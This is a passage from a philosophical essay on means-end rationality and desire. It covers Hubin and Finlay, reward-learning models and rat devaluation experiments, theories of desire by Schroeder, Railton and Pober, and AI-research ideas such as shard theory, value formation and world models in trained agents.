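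On this account, a descriptive theory can ground the norm, because both Mara's values and what would promote them are matters of fact. But the norm has less authority than many philosophers wanted. Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have on his theory. He also admits that someone may find the question of what serves her own values uninteresting, and that he couldn't refute her. Mara is unlikely to find it uninteresting, since she cares about her health and the answer tells her how to protect it.

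Hubin doesn't quite ground means-end coherence, though. If the railway has added an 8:25 train, Mara's values don't require her to take the 8:10, but she is still incoherent if she believes they do. Hubin recognizes a separate evaluation based on the agent's beliefs, which would handle this case. His account is harder to extend to someone who intends something she doesn't value. The man who goes out for rum against his better judgement may value nothing about the trip, but means-end coherence applies to him too.

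### Finlay's denial

Finlay thinks the authority of the instrumental norm comes from confusing several principles. A genuine command of reason must be one that people can violate but can reasonably be expected to follow. He tries successive versions of the norm and argues that none meets both conditions.

| Version of the norm | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| If you desire an end, do whatever is a means to it. | It would require superhuman feats, means you have never heard of, and every alternative means at once. |
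| If you desire an end, do what you believe is the necessary means within your power. | If you want to give your wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, you ought to steal it. |
| If you desire an end, try to take that means or stop desiring the end. | If you think that only killing half of humanity would bring world peace, you must try to kill them or stop wanting peace. |
| If you intend an end, intend that means or stop intending the end. | It is reasonable, but Finlay argues that nobody can violate it. |

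The last version is close to the norm that Mara violates. Finlay argues that she can't violate it. He starts from the idea that intending an end is intending to act so as to bring it about, and infers that anyone who intends an end intends the necessary means to it, at least under the description "the necessary means". It doesn't immediately follow that she intends the particular action she believes to be the means. Suppose a man wants to avoid stepping on a kitten in the dark and believes that he must turn on the light to see it. He also knows that turning on the light will startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them.

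Finlay explains the difference by saying that an intention is a disposition to keep one's deliberation aimed at something. The man's deliberation isn't aimed at startling the fish. But as long as he is trying to do what is necessary to see the kitten, and believes that this includes turning on the light, his deliberation will be aimed at turning on the light. So he intends to turn it on. If the same holds for Mara, she intends to take the train as long as she intends to be at her appointment and has the relevant belief in mind.

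Finlay therefore has to redescribe apparent cases of incoherence. A smoker who has resolved to quit may light a cigarette because he thinks he can quit tomorrow, in which case refusing this one isn't necessary for his end. If he had resolved never to smoke again, Finlay thinks the smoker must have abandoned that resolution, perhaps replacing it with a promise that this cigarette will be the last. On Finlay's view, Mara has likewise stopped intending to be at her appointment, though she may still wish to be there.

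That may be true of many smokers, but if an intention is a disposition, it may sometimes fail to have its usual effect. Suppose that while Mara is lying in bed, a friend invites her to breakfast at nine, and she declines because of her appointment. Her intention still seems to guide her plans, even though she hasn't decided to take the train. Finlay could say that she has lost track of the time. He allows that people can overlook intentions they still have, but suggests that such lapses may be failures of memory, or that the person doesn't really intend the end at that moment. Neither explanation seems right if Mara is watching the clock as she declines.

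Raz argues that guilt, remorse and feelings of conflict can show that a person still has an end she isn't pursuing. Finlay answers that people can have the same feelings about things they merely desire. He is right that Mara's dismay at 8:15 doesn't prove that she intended to go. But her turning down breakfast is better evidence, because people don't usually keep time free for things they have stopped intending to do.

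Finlay can still explain much of what people say about rationality. He suggests that we call people irrational when a fleeting passion leads them to act against their stable desires, as when a footballer fouls an opponent in a rage and costs his team the match. When we say that someone ought to take some means, we are usually telling her what would achieve an end, not reporting a command of reason. "You ought to take the 8:10" is good advice relative to Mara's desire to be at her appointment, and it needs no further norm telling her to satisfy her desires.

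Finlay holds that there is no norm of means-end coherence, so a descriptive theory hasn't failed by not grounding one. If so, the means-end law has no exceptions in the cases that matter, but this is no longer an objection to the theory. However, the view implies that Mara, who is turning down breakfast while watching the clock, no longer intends to be at her appointment.

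## Desire as a product of reward learning

Finlay's denial is hard to accept because Mara seems to still have her end when she fails to act on it. Research on learning suggests how this could happen. Animals and people seem to learn from reward in two ways. One uses predictions about what an action will lead to and the other doesn't, so the two can favour different actions. Some philosophers identify desires with states of the system that learns from reward. Such a system corrects itself when experience differs from what was predicted, and this correction looks rather like a norm described in purely causal terms.

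### The prediction error

In learning theory, a reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens dispositions, which is not the same as what the learner comes to want. Imagine a rat that presses a lever, gets a food pellet and eats it. In the standard model, the rat has a stored value for each action, which estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, a prediction error δ measures how far things went better or worse than expected:

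δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the action has just produced, V is the action's stored value, V′ is the stored value of whatever the rat does next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The stored value then moves part of the way towards what happened:

new V = V + αδ

The learning rate α is also between 0 and 1. Suppose eating a pellet gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and both stored values start at 0. Nothing of value follows eating, so V′ is 0 at that step.

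| Step | Prediction error | New stored value |
|---|---|---|
| First pellet, pressing | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| First pellet, eating | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Second pellet, pressing | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 |
| Second pellet, eating | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |

Pressing gains no value from the first pellet, because eating has no stored value yet when the rat presses. The second time, pressing gains value because it now leads to something valuable, although pressing itself never produces a reward. After many pellets, eating has a value of 10 and pressing has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The errors are then zero, so learning stops.

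In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. They fired when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

A rat that always chooses the action with the highest stored value is using model-free control, and it doesn't need to represent what pressing leads to. Under model-based control, the rat predicts each action's outcome and evaluates that outcome as it chooses. If it expects a pellet from pressing and values the pellet at 10, it values pressing at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two methods agree at first.

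The model-free and model-based values of pressing the lever differ if the food loses its value. Suppose an experimenter takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets and then makes it ill, so that the value of eating a pellet falls to −5. The learning rule changes the value of an action only after the rat performs it, so the stored, model-free value of pressing is still 9. The model-based value falls to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 as soon as the rat recalculates it. Given a choice between pressing the lever and grooming itself, which has a value of 0, a model-free rat will press and a model-based rat will groom.

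The difference would soon disappear if pressing still produced pellets. The error after the first press would be 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 9 = −13.5, which would cut the stored value to 2.25, and a second press would bring it below zero. Experimenters therefore test the rats without giving them food. Pressing without getting food also lowers the stored value, but by just as much in rats that still like the pellets, so the two groups can be compared.

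*Moral Learning* (Railton 2017) describes recordings from rats in mazes that provide some direct evidence that rats predict outcomes. When a rat that knows a maze, but hasn't overlearned it, comes to an important junction, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down each path. If the rat takes one path and doesn't hear the click of the food tray opening, activity can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. While rats rest, the activity even traces short cuts they have never taken.

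The distinction matters for interpretivists, who attribute beliefs and desires based on choices. The lecture *We Need a Shared Understanding* concludes that if people have both kinds of process, decision theory can't tell us what beliefs and desires are. For example, if we took the rat's pressing as evidence of what it wants, we might conclude that it wants pellets, even though it would refuse to eat one.

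### Rats that no longer want the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), carried out the experiment with real rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then made some rats ill after eating the first food and the others ill after eating the second, so the groups differed only in which food they had learned to avoid. In a test without food, the rats that had learned to avoid the first food pressed the lever less than the others. The stored value of pressing should have been the same in both groups, so something about the outcome must have influenced their behavior.

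Dickinson uses two tests for whether an action is goal-directed. *Actions and Habits* (2018) explains that the desire criterion requires behaviour to change when the value of the outcome changes, whereas the belief criterion requires that this change depend on the causal relation between the action and the outcome. Chicks that Wayne Hershberger studied in the 1980s show why the second test is needed. They clearly wanted food, but he made the bowl move away twice as fast as they ran towards it, so they could reach it only by running away from it. They kept chasing it, so they apparently weren't approaching the food because of what that led to, even though approaching food looks goal-directed. Rats' lever pressing, by contrast, is sensitive to the causal relation. If pellets start arriving just as often whether they press or not, rats press less, though they like the pellets as much as ever.

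Dickinson's definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, requires the two representations to combine "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". Although "rationalizes" sounds normative, the tests don't require the word. They only check whether pressing depends on what the rat expects and how much it values that, so a rat can pass them without anyone assuming that it ought to stop pressing.

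The model-based value doesn't always fall as soon as the calculation predicts. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found that some rats pressed less after the illness only once they had tasted the pellets again. These rats had to learn by tasting the food that they no longer liked it before this could affect what they did to get it.

### The effect of long training

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Making the rats ill after they ate the pellets reduced later pressing in the 100-pellet group but not in the 500-pellet group. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues got a similar result in 1995 with 120 and 360 pellets. The usual explanation is that the rats with more training had formed a habit, so the sight of the lever made them press whether or not they still wanted the food.

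Dickinson's own, more specific explanation is that a rat that presses steadily no longer experiences periods in which it doesn't press and gets nothing, so it loses track of the fact that pressing produces the food. This fits the finding that rats trained with two actions for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation much longer, since each time they do one thing they are not doing the other. It also fits the finding that habits form more readily on schedules where food becomes available after unpredictable intervals, because pressing faster then makes little difference to how much a rat gets.

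The evidence about people is weaker. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by training people for longer. In 2022 a preregistered study in four laboratories found no overall effect of the amount of training, though exploratory results suggested that stress might matter. People do have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons may not be enough to create them.

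Pressing for unwanted food also doesn't prove that a rat is acting from habit. The rat may be confused or have forgotten what pressing leads to. Or it may know that pressing leads to the food and no longer want the food, but fail to connect the two. This last failure is similar to Mara's, and the standard devaluation test can't distinguish it from a habit.

### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that separates the two kinds of control in people without devaluing anything. Each of 17 volunteers made 201 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and otherwise to a blue one, while B usually led to the blue screen. On each screen, the volunteer chose between two more symbols, whose probabilities of paying out money drifted slowly over the session.

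The revealing cases come after a rare transition. Suppose a volunteer chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds and wins. Let both first choices and both screens have a value of 0.5 beforehand, with a win worth 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. A purely model-free learner credits A with the win, and its stored value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. B stays at 0.5, so the learner repeats A. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75 and works out what each symbol is likely to lead to:

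A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

This learner switches to B, because B is the better way of getting back to the blue screen.

The volunteers used both methods. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, as the model-free method predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based method predicts. When Daw's team fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the typical weight on the model-based part was about 0.4. In 2016, Claire Gillan and colleagues found the same mixture in online samples of 548 and 1,413 people. Participants who reported more compulsive behaviour relied less on the model-based method.

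It is less clear that the model-free part is real. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave volunteers fuller instructions and a story that explained the transitions, and found that nearly all of their behaviour was model-based. Some people in earlier studies may have been planning with a wrong idea of how the task worked. If so, their only fault was a false belief, the one kind of practical error Hume recognized. Wouter Kool and colleagues showed by simulation in 2016 that, in Daw's original version of the task, someone who relied on stored values would win about as much money as someone who planned.

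### Desires as states of the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder uses the science of reward learning to explain what desires are. Desires move people to act, give them pleasure when satisfied, and determine what counts as a reward for them. Schroeder thinks only the last is essential. In his view, to desire something intrinsically, or for its own sake, is to represent it as a reward, which means that the representation tends to contribute to the signal that drives learning.

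Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, build a theory of good will and virtue on this account. They treat intrinsic desires as a natural kind, like water, whose nature we have to discover, and hold that desires commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back in rhythm with his partner and sees her smile. If the smile produces a positive learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, the smile is a reward for him, and he wanted it or something it stands for, such as her approval. The desire is distinct from the momentary signal, and Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares it to wiring that makes a bulb light up if someone presses the switch.

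The reward-learning account can handle the case of the man whose implanted chip makes him turn on radios. If playing radios have no effect on what he learns, he doesn't want them to play. But Pober points out that another man's reward system could respond to radios while he is otherwise just as indifferent to them, and it is not obvious that this man wants them on either.

A review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he moves between two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person knowingly receives for what she has done. In the psychologist's sense, it is whatever reinforces behaviour, whether or not she notices. Learning theory may explain reward in the second sense without explaining what people want. The review also objects that, on Schroeder's account, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means of keeping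 things like her blood sugar at the right level. This seems to confuse the function of hunger with what the child wants. Findings from neuroscience also complicate the theory, because dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and 14 percent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain.

Pober accepts most of the theory but thinks it identifies desire with the wrong state. In his example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs and is sure she will hate them, but she tries some to be polite and loves them. If wanting something is being organized so that getting it produces a reward signal, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along. One could answer that she wanted only a certain kind of taste, which frog legs turned out to have. Pober instead proposes that a person desires something when their reward system predicts that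 it will be rewarding, so Marge begins to want frog legs when she learns what they are like.

Neither version implies the means-end law that followed from Stalnaker's definitions. A review of Arpaly and Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that their theory makes neither motivation nor pleasure essential to desire. Mara could therefore want to be at her appointment and have no tendency to go. This allows for her failure but doesn't explain why it is a failure, since a state whose essence is to shape future learning can still do so while she lies in bed.

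### Railton's account

Peter Railton thinks that desire involves a standard of its own. His chapter "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire," in *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, eds., 2017), begins with a lawyer who has worked for years to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She succeeds ahead of schedule and finds that she doesn't want this life after all. On the orthodox view, she always wanted a satisfying life and has only corrected her false belief that a partnership would provide one. Railton argues that her desire has also changed through learning.

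He starts with belief. Hume held that believing something differs from merely imagining it by a feeling, which people can't summon at will and which makes them rely on the idea. Railton takes this to be a feeling of confidence, and gives the example of a watch that he trusts at home but not in the tropics, where it is erratic. There he still believes that it is twelve o'clock, but less firmly, and he looks for confirmation before an important meeting. He then defines belief and desire in parallel:

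| | Belief that p | Desire that p |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling towards p | A degree of confidence in p | A degree of attraction to p |
| What the feeling produces | An expectation that things are as p represents them | An expectation that p will be satisfying or beneficial, and motivation to bring it about |
| How experience changes the feeling | It grows or weakens as the expectation is met or violated | It grows or weakens as the expectation is met, exceeded or disappointed |

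The last row gives the learning rule in words. The lawyer's attraction to being a partner produced an expectation, and when the reality fell short, the attraction weakened. Railton argues that this can be learning even though an attraction can't be true or false. A confidence of 70 percent can't be true or false either, and people still learn by adjusting their confidence to the evidence.

On this view a desire has both directions of fit. Its motivational part leads a person to change the world, while its evaluative part can be out of proportion to what the desired thing is worth. Railton supports this division with work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes liking from wanting. Dogs whose stomachs experimenters kept full through a tube still wanted to eat when they saw food, which counts against psychologists' earlier view that animals eat to remove a deficit. Railton thinks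 the dogs wanted to eat because they liked eating. In addiction, wanting continues without liking, and people crave a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure.

*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) raises an objection to an earlier version of the theory. Someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new and pleasant taste seems to want the taste, and the fruit only as a means to it. If so, disappointment corrects her belief about the fruit but not her desire for a new and pleasant taste. Railton can reply with Hume's observation that people often remain drawn to a nearby pleasure even when they are convinced that a distant one is better, so correcting a belief about value is not the same as correcting an attraction. The reply is good, but it doesn't show that the lawyer's desire for a satisfying life, or anyone's most basic desire, can be mistaken. Railton claims to have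 shown only that learning is possible in core cases. A desire that one's grandchildren flourish after one's death would be a hard case, because the person who has it won't be alive to be disappointed.

### Reward as evidence

In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell start from remarks like "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it". They distinguish learning, in which a system's behaviour adapts to its surroundings, from learning about something, in which the system updates a representation of that thing. They argue that people learn about their own values in this second sense, using reward as evidence.

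In their example, someone tries a dish of escamoles, enjoys it and concludes that she values it. Then she hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. When she hears that they are healthy, she raises her estimate again without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that people are averse to eating insects whatever their values, so her disgust isn't good evidence of what she values.

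Some invented probabilities show how this last step works. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that escamoles suit her values, and that she would feel disgust with probability 0.2 if they did and 0.8 if they didn't. Feeling disgust should then lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. But suppose a built-in aversion to insects would by itself produce disgust with probability 0.9. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 if escamoles suit her values and 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 if they don't. Her estimate should fall only to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.98), or about 0.48, because the aversion makes disgust likely either way. The simple learning rule can't make this correction because it doesn't take into account where a reward came from.

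Despite the title, it is doubtful that the proposal gets from "is" to "ought". For Wentworth and Lorell, a person's values are a structure in her mind, so what she learns from reward is a fact about herself, such as that she values escamoles. It follows that she ought to eat some only if people ought to pursue what they value. The norms that apply to her estimate of her values are norms on belief, so the proposal has the same difficulty as cognitivism. Mara may have learned exactly what she values, and satisfied every norm on belief, and still not get up.

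### Whether a prediction error is a mistake

The error term δ in the learning rule is only a difference between two quantities, although the word "error" suggests a norm. It is positive when things go better than expected, and someone who gets a pleasant surprise has done nothing wrong. Calling δ an adjustment signal would not change the mathematics. If there is a norm here, it must come from what the adjustments are supposed to achieve.

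Habits are a problem for the idea that following a reward-learning rule makes an agent rational. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it won't eat has followed the rule at every step. The value it learned for pressing was accurate at the time, and nothing in the rule required the rat to revise it. Yet we would think a person irrational if she knowingly did the same. Habits save effort and usually work well, but that doesn't justify pressing the lever when the food is no longer wanted.

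Addiction is a harder case because the learning itself may lead people astray. In 2004 David Redish proposed a model in which a drug acts directly on the dopamine signal, keeping the prediction error after each dose above a positive minimum, however well the user predicts the effect. Suppose that minimum is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each dose then adds at least 1 to the stored value of taking the drug. After twenty more doses, a value that had settled at 10 will have risen to at least 30, although the drug feels no better than before. Later experiments count against the model as a full account of cocaine. Rats learn to ignore a cue that adds nothing to what they already expect about the drug, which they shouldn't do if the drug always seemed better than expected. But the model shows that a system can produce a compulsion while applying the learning rule correctly.

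Which state counts as the desire also determines what is wrong with the addict. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, addiction distorts her predictions of reward but leaves her intrinsic desires unchanged. Her drug-taking therefore doesn't come from those desires, and Arpaly and Schroeder infer that she may be less responsible for it. On Pober's view, the predictions are her desires, so she is doing what she wants. Even if one of these views correctly identifies the state that best fits the role of desire, it doesn't follow that her actions ought to serve that state. Sinhababu's theory had the same difficulty with a desire's lasting strength and its momentary force.

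Railton thinks motivation goes wrong when it escapes the control of evaluation. He describes desire as "built" to guide action by values and to learn values from outcomes, and says these are aims in the evolutionary sense. His standard is therefore a kind of proper function, and it faces the same problems as other norms based on function. He also says that a change of desire counts as learning only if the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. "Genuine value" is normative, and we can't simply replace it with "experienced reward". If we did, someone whose drug was always exactly as pleasant as she expected would have nothing to correct, even if the drug was ruining her life.

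Even if we accept Railton's standard, it yields a different norm from the one Mara violates. Under it, people should proportion their desires to what they find when they satisfy them. This norm governs ends, which many of Hume's followers would not expect from him, and has little to do with means. Railton also reports that activity in the reward system has properties that decision theorists require of preferences, including transitivity. This is interesting evidence about how brains represent value, but if someone's brain activity lacked these properties, the finding wouldn't show that she was at fault.

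Correction by experience also requires repetition. Howard refuses the injections that would let him live past fifty, so he will never have a chance to learn from the result. If he is irrational, he is already irrational when he refuses, before he could receive any error signal.

The distinction between the two kinds of control helps explain Mara's case. Suppose that staying in bed has a stored value of 8 after hundreds of comfortable mornings. When she thinks about the surgeon, she predicts the results of taking the train and values them at 20. If her choice this morning depends mostly on stored values, she will stay in bed, but she will still turn down breakfast with a friend because she intends to be at the appointment. Finlay's claim that she must have given up her end then looks unnecessary. But both values are learned from reward, and the learning rule doesn't specify which one should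 determine what she does.

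## How a world model could make trained dispositions coherent

Mara's stored values incline her to stay in bed, while her predictions incline her to see the surgeon. Some AI researchers think that an agent like her would tend to become more coherent as its predictions improved. If they are right, coherence might have a purely causal explanation, even though reward shaped each of the agent's dispositions separately. The proposal has four steps.

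1. Reward strengthens separate dispositions, each tied to the kind of situation in which it paid off. A warm bed triggers staying in it, and a ringing phone triggers answering it.
2. The agent also learns to predict what will happen, since it can check its predictions against experience whether or not any reward follows. It acquires a world model, which is an internal representation that predicts what would follow from each available action.
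3. The agent uses the world model to work out what each disposition leads to. Mara foresees that if she stays in bed, she will miss the surgeon.
4. It compares the predicted outcomes and does whatever leads to the best one.

The predictions in step 3 are practical beliefs in the sense that they are about what an action would bring about. None of the four steps includes a claim about what the agent ought to do. But step 4 requires a way of valuing outcomes, which the agent doesn't get from learning to predict them.

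### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the best-known version of this idea, shard theory, in 2022. A shard is a learned circuit that influences behaviour in the contexts that activate it. *Shard Theory*, an overview, begins with a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue more or less by accident. The sugar triggers an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations have just been running, including one that responds to a red disk in front of him. If his crying brought the lollipop within reach, the circuit strengthens that too. It doesn't separate the computations that led to the reward from others that happened to be running, so he ends up with many dispositions that merely tended to go with reward.

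Reward comes too rarely to teach the baby much about the world, so the theory adds learning by prediction. He might predict what is at the edge of his vision and then look. If his shards share what they detect, they all draw on one world model. Otherwise, each shard has its own, which guides him only while that shard is active.

Larger shards can use predictions to influence which shards will be strong later. In the overview's example, a student turns down a prestigious law school because she expects life there to strengthen an egotistical streak she dislikes. Shard theorists call this negotiation between shards. If the negotiation were perfect, a person would act roughly as if maximizing a utility function that blends what the shards favour, but if it were poor, the person might alternate between carefully avoiding bars and binge drinking.

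Many people are more like the drinker than the maximizer, and the theory doesn't guarantee progress from one to the other. The overview calls the theory a research programme that will probably not succeed. It also says the theory can't easily explain how people get better at learning from mistakes long after making them, because a better understanding shouldn't change how a simple reward circuit assigns credit. This leaves a serious gap in the theory's account of how understanding could change a disposition.

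### Turning heuristics into goals

Thane Ruthenis's essay *Value Formation* gives a more definite account of how this could happen. In this model, an agent starts with heuristics, each of which prompts an action in response to some feature of the situation. Training then adds a general planner, which takes a target and searches the world model for actions that would reach it.

At first the planner can't use the knowledge built into the heuristics, because each heuristic is only a tendency to act. It therefore imagines situations, notes which action each heuristic would prompt, and infers what that heuristic tends to achieve. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who becomes alert when she hears crunching noises in a forest at night. Once she realizes that her alertness protects her from predators, she can also avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall and watch for strange smells.

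In the last stage, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, the planner looks for general goals behind the narrow ones. A vain man who grew up wanting expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he really wanted status, and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. A smoker who cares about his health may trace his smoking to a wish to relax and look cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead. Ruthenis expects agents to do this because they would otherwise work against their own past and future actions and be open to money pumps, because going through a long list of narrow goals is slow, and because general goals are more useful in unfamiliar surroundings.

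Turner raised several objections in the comments on the essay. He doesn't see why heuristics would lose control to the planner instead of continuing to direct it. An agent that wants ice cream can plan how to get it without the planner turning that desire into a desire for something else. He thinks of utility as a measure for weighing trade-offs in a particular context, not as a target that an agent pursues everywhere. He is also wary of inferring what training will produce from what it would be advantageous for training to produce.

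In reply, Ruthenis changed position and argued that competing dispositions would not unify themselves, but that training would build a tendency to unify goals into any sufficiently advanced mind, because an agent with one goal close to the training objective would do better in varied environments. This reply relies on the kind of inference that Turner distrusts. It also changes the explanation, since coherence would now come from a training process that favours it and not just from having a world model. The forest example supports the weaker claim that understanding a disposition gives an agent better means to an end it already has.

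### Desires attached to a world model

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes an agent that plans from the start. (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward.) The agent's desires are values attached to things in its world model. A separate process changes the value of whatever the agent was thinking about in response to each prediction error.

This process has no understanding of the world or of what the desires are about, so Byrnes thinks the desires are bound to be somewhat incoherent. An agent may find a plan attractive when thinking about it one way and unattractive when thinking about it another way. Mara might value her trip at 20 when she thinks of it as seeing the surgeon, and at −3 when she thinks of it as standing on a cold platform. With a perfect world model, she would know that these are the same trip, but not which value to use.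 Byrnes thinks such conflicts may lessen over time, though he says this is not certain.

Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another. On this usage, someone who says she exercised without wanting to must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. Byrnes calls this almost tautological. It may be a useful way to describe the mechanism, but if Mara's end is whatever she finds most desirable at the time, she could never fail to pursue it, so Korsgaard's objection applies again.

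### Wanting reward

An agent can learn from reward without wanting it, because reward adds value to whatever the learning process credits, which need not be the reward itself. This makes coherence harder to explain than it would be if every agent trained by reward wanted reward above all and desired everything else as a means to it.

Byrnes gives two reasons why an agent often won't come to value its reward signal. Credit tends to go to things that come just before an unexpected reward, and the signal comes slightly too late. Credit also stops once the agent can predict the reward, because there is then no prediction error. If a child already expects the reward from eating sweets, and learns years later that a certain signal in her brain accompanies the pleasure, the signal gains no value.

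An agent also can't want reward itself unless its world model represents reward. *Value Formation* compares this to evolution, which could not have made Stone Age people aim at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Even agents that know about reward may avoid it. *Shard Theory* points out that most people know heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry but don't take it, because they foresee that they would then neglect everything else they care about.

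An agent may still come to want reward among other things, as most people want to feel good among other things. An engineer could also design a planner to choose whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. But the planner would have that aim because of its design, and learning from reward doesn't by itself give an agent one ultimate end.

### Estimating the state and acting on the estimate

Mathematical results also connect beliefs, desires and successful action. An agent often can't observe the state of the world directly and has to act on what it has seen so far. According to the separation principle, a result in control theory, an optimal policy can consist of two separate parts under fairly general conditions. One part estimates the state from past observations and actions, and the other chooses an action using only that estimate.

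In the simplest case, where the system changes linearly, the noise is normally distributed and the costs are quadratic, the agent can act exactly as it would if its best estimate were certainly true. In other cases it needs a probability for every possible state. Suppose going to the station is worth 20 to Mara if the train is running and 0 if it isn't, while a taxi is worth 12 either way. If she is 80 percent sure the train is running, the station is worth 16, so she should go there. If she is 55 percent sure, her best guess is still that the train is running, but the station is worth only 11, so she should take the taxi. Her choice should be the same whether she got the 55 percent from a website or an announcement.

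The principle implies that an optimal agent can have this structure, but not that every optimal agent does, let alone every agent that learned by trial and error. It helps to explain why beliefs and desires can be separate, but it assumes that the agent's values, such as Mara's 20, 0 and 12, are already coherent.

### World models in competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1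 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Suppose P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only how the agent would act on each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001 steps.

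The proof uses an agent's choice between two incompatible goals to determine which one the agent is more likely to achieve. Suppose a robot will try a door 100 times and must commit beforehand to either finding it open more than 40 times or finding it open 40 times or fewer. If the robot is good at such tasks, its choice indicates whether the door opens more or less than about 40 percent of the time. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows down the probability.

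Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need a world model if it pursues only goals that its next action must achieve. They tested their method for recovering world models in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The models became more accurate as the agents mastered longer sequences of goals.

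The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment. It shows that a model is encoded in how the agent acts, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or that its preferences are coherent. The proof doesn't assume the axioms of rational preference, and someone else supplies the goal each time. A robot may be equally excellent at bringing about A and B when told to, without preferring one to the other.

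### Perfect predictions and circular preferences

Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. For example, a robot might move between three rooms, each with two buttons, and know exactly which outcome each button will bring. The outcomes, A, B and C, arrive the next day and are the same whichever room the robot chose them in. But reward has shaped the robot's valuations separately in each room.

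| Room | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice offered | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 | A or B | A |
| Green | 1 | 3 | 2 | B or C | B |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 3 | C or A | C |

The robot always takes the means to the outcome it values more, so its means fit its ends. But it prefers A to B in the red room, B to C in the green room and C to A in the blue room. Its world model contains no mistakes, so better predictions can't remove this cycle. Using one valuation in every room would remove it. If the robot used the red room's values everywhere, for instance, it would choose A over C in the blue room.

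Good predictions may still protect the robot from a simple money pump. If it predicts that a series of paid swaps would only return it to the outcome it started with, it can refuse the first swap without changing its valuations.

One could object that the robot doesn't have circular preferences. Perhaps it cares which room it chooses in, just as Broome's Maurice cares about what he has turned down. Preferences often depend harmlessly on the situation. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the hypothalamus raises the appeal of plans that involve eating when an animal is hungry and lowers it when the animal is overfull. An animal can coherently prefer food to sleep when hungry and sleep to food when full.

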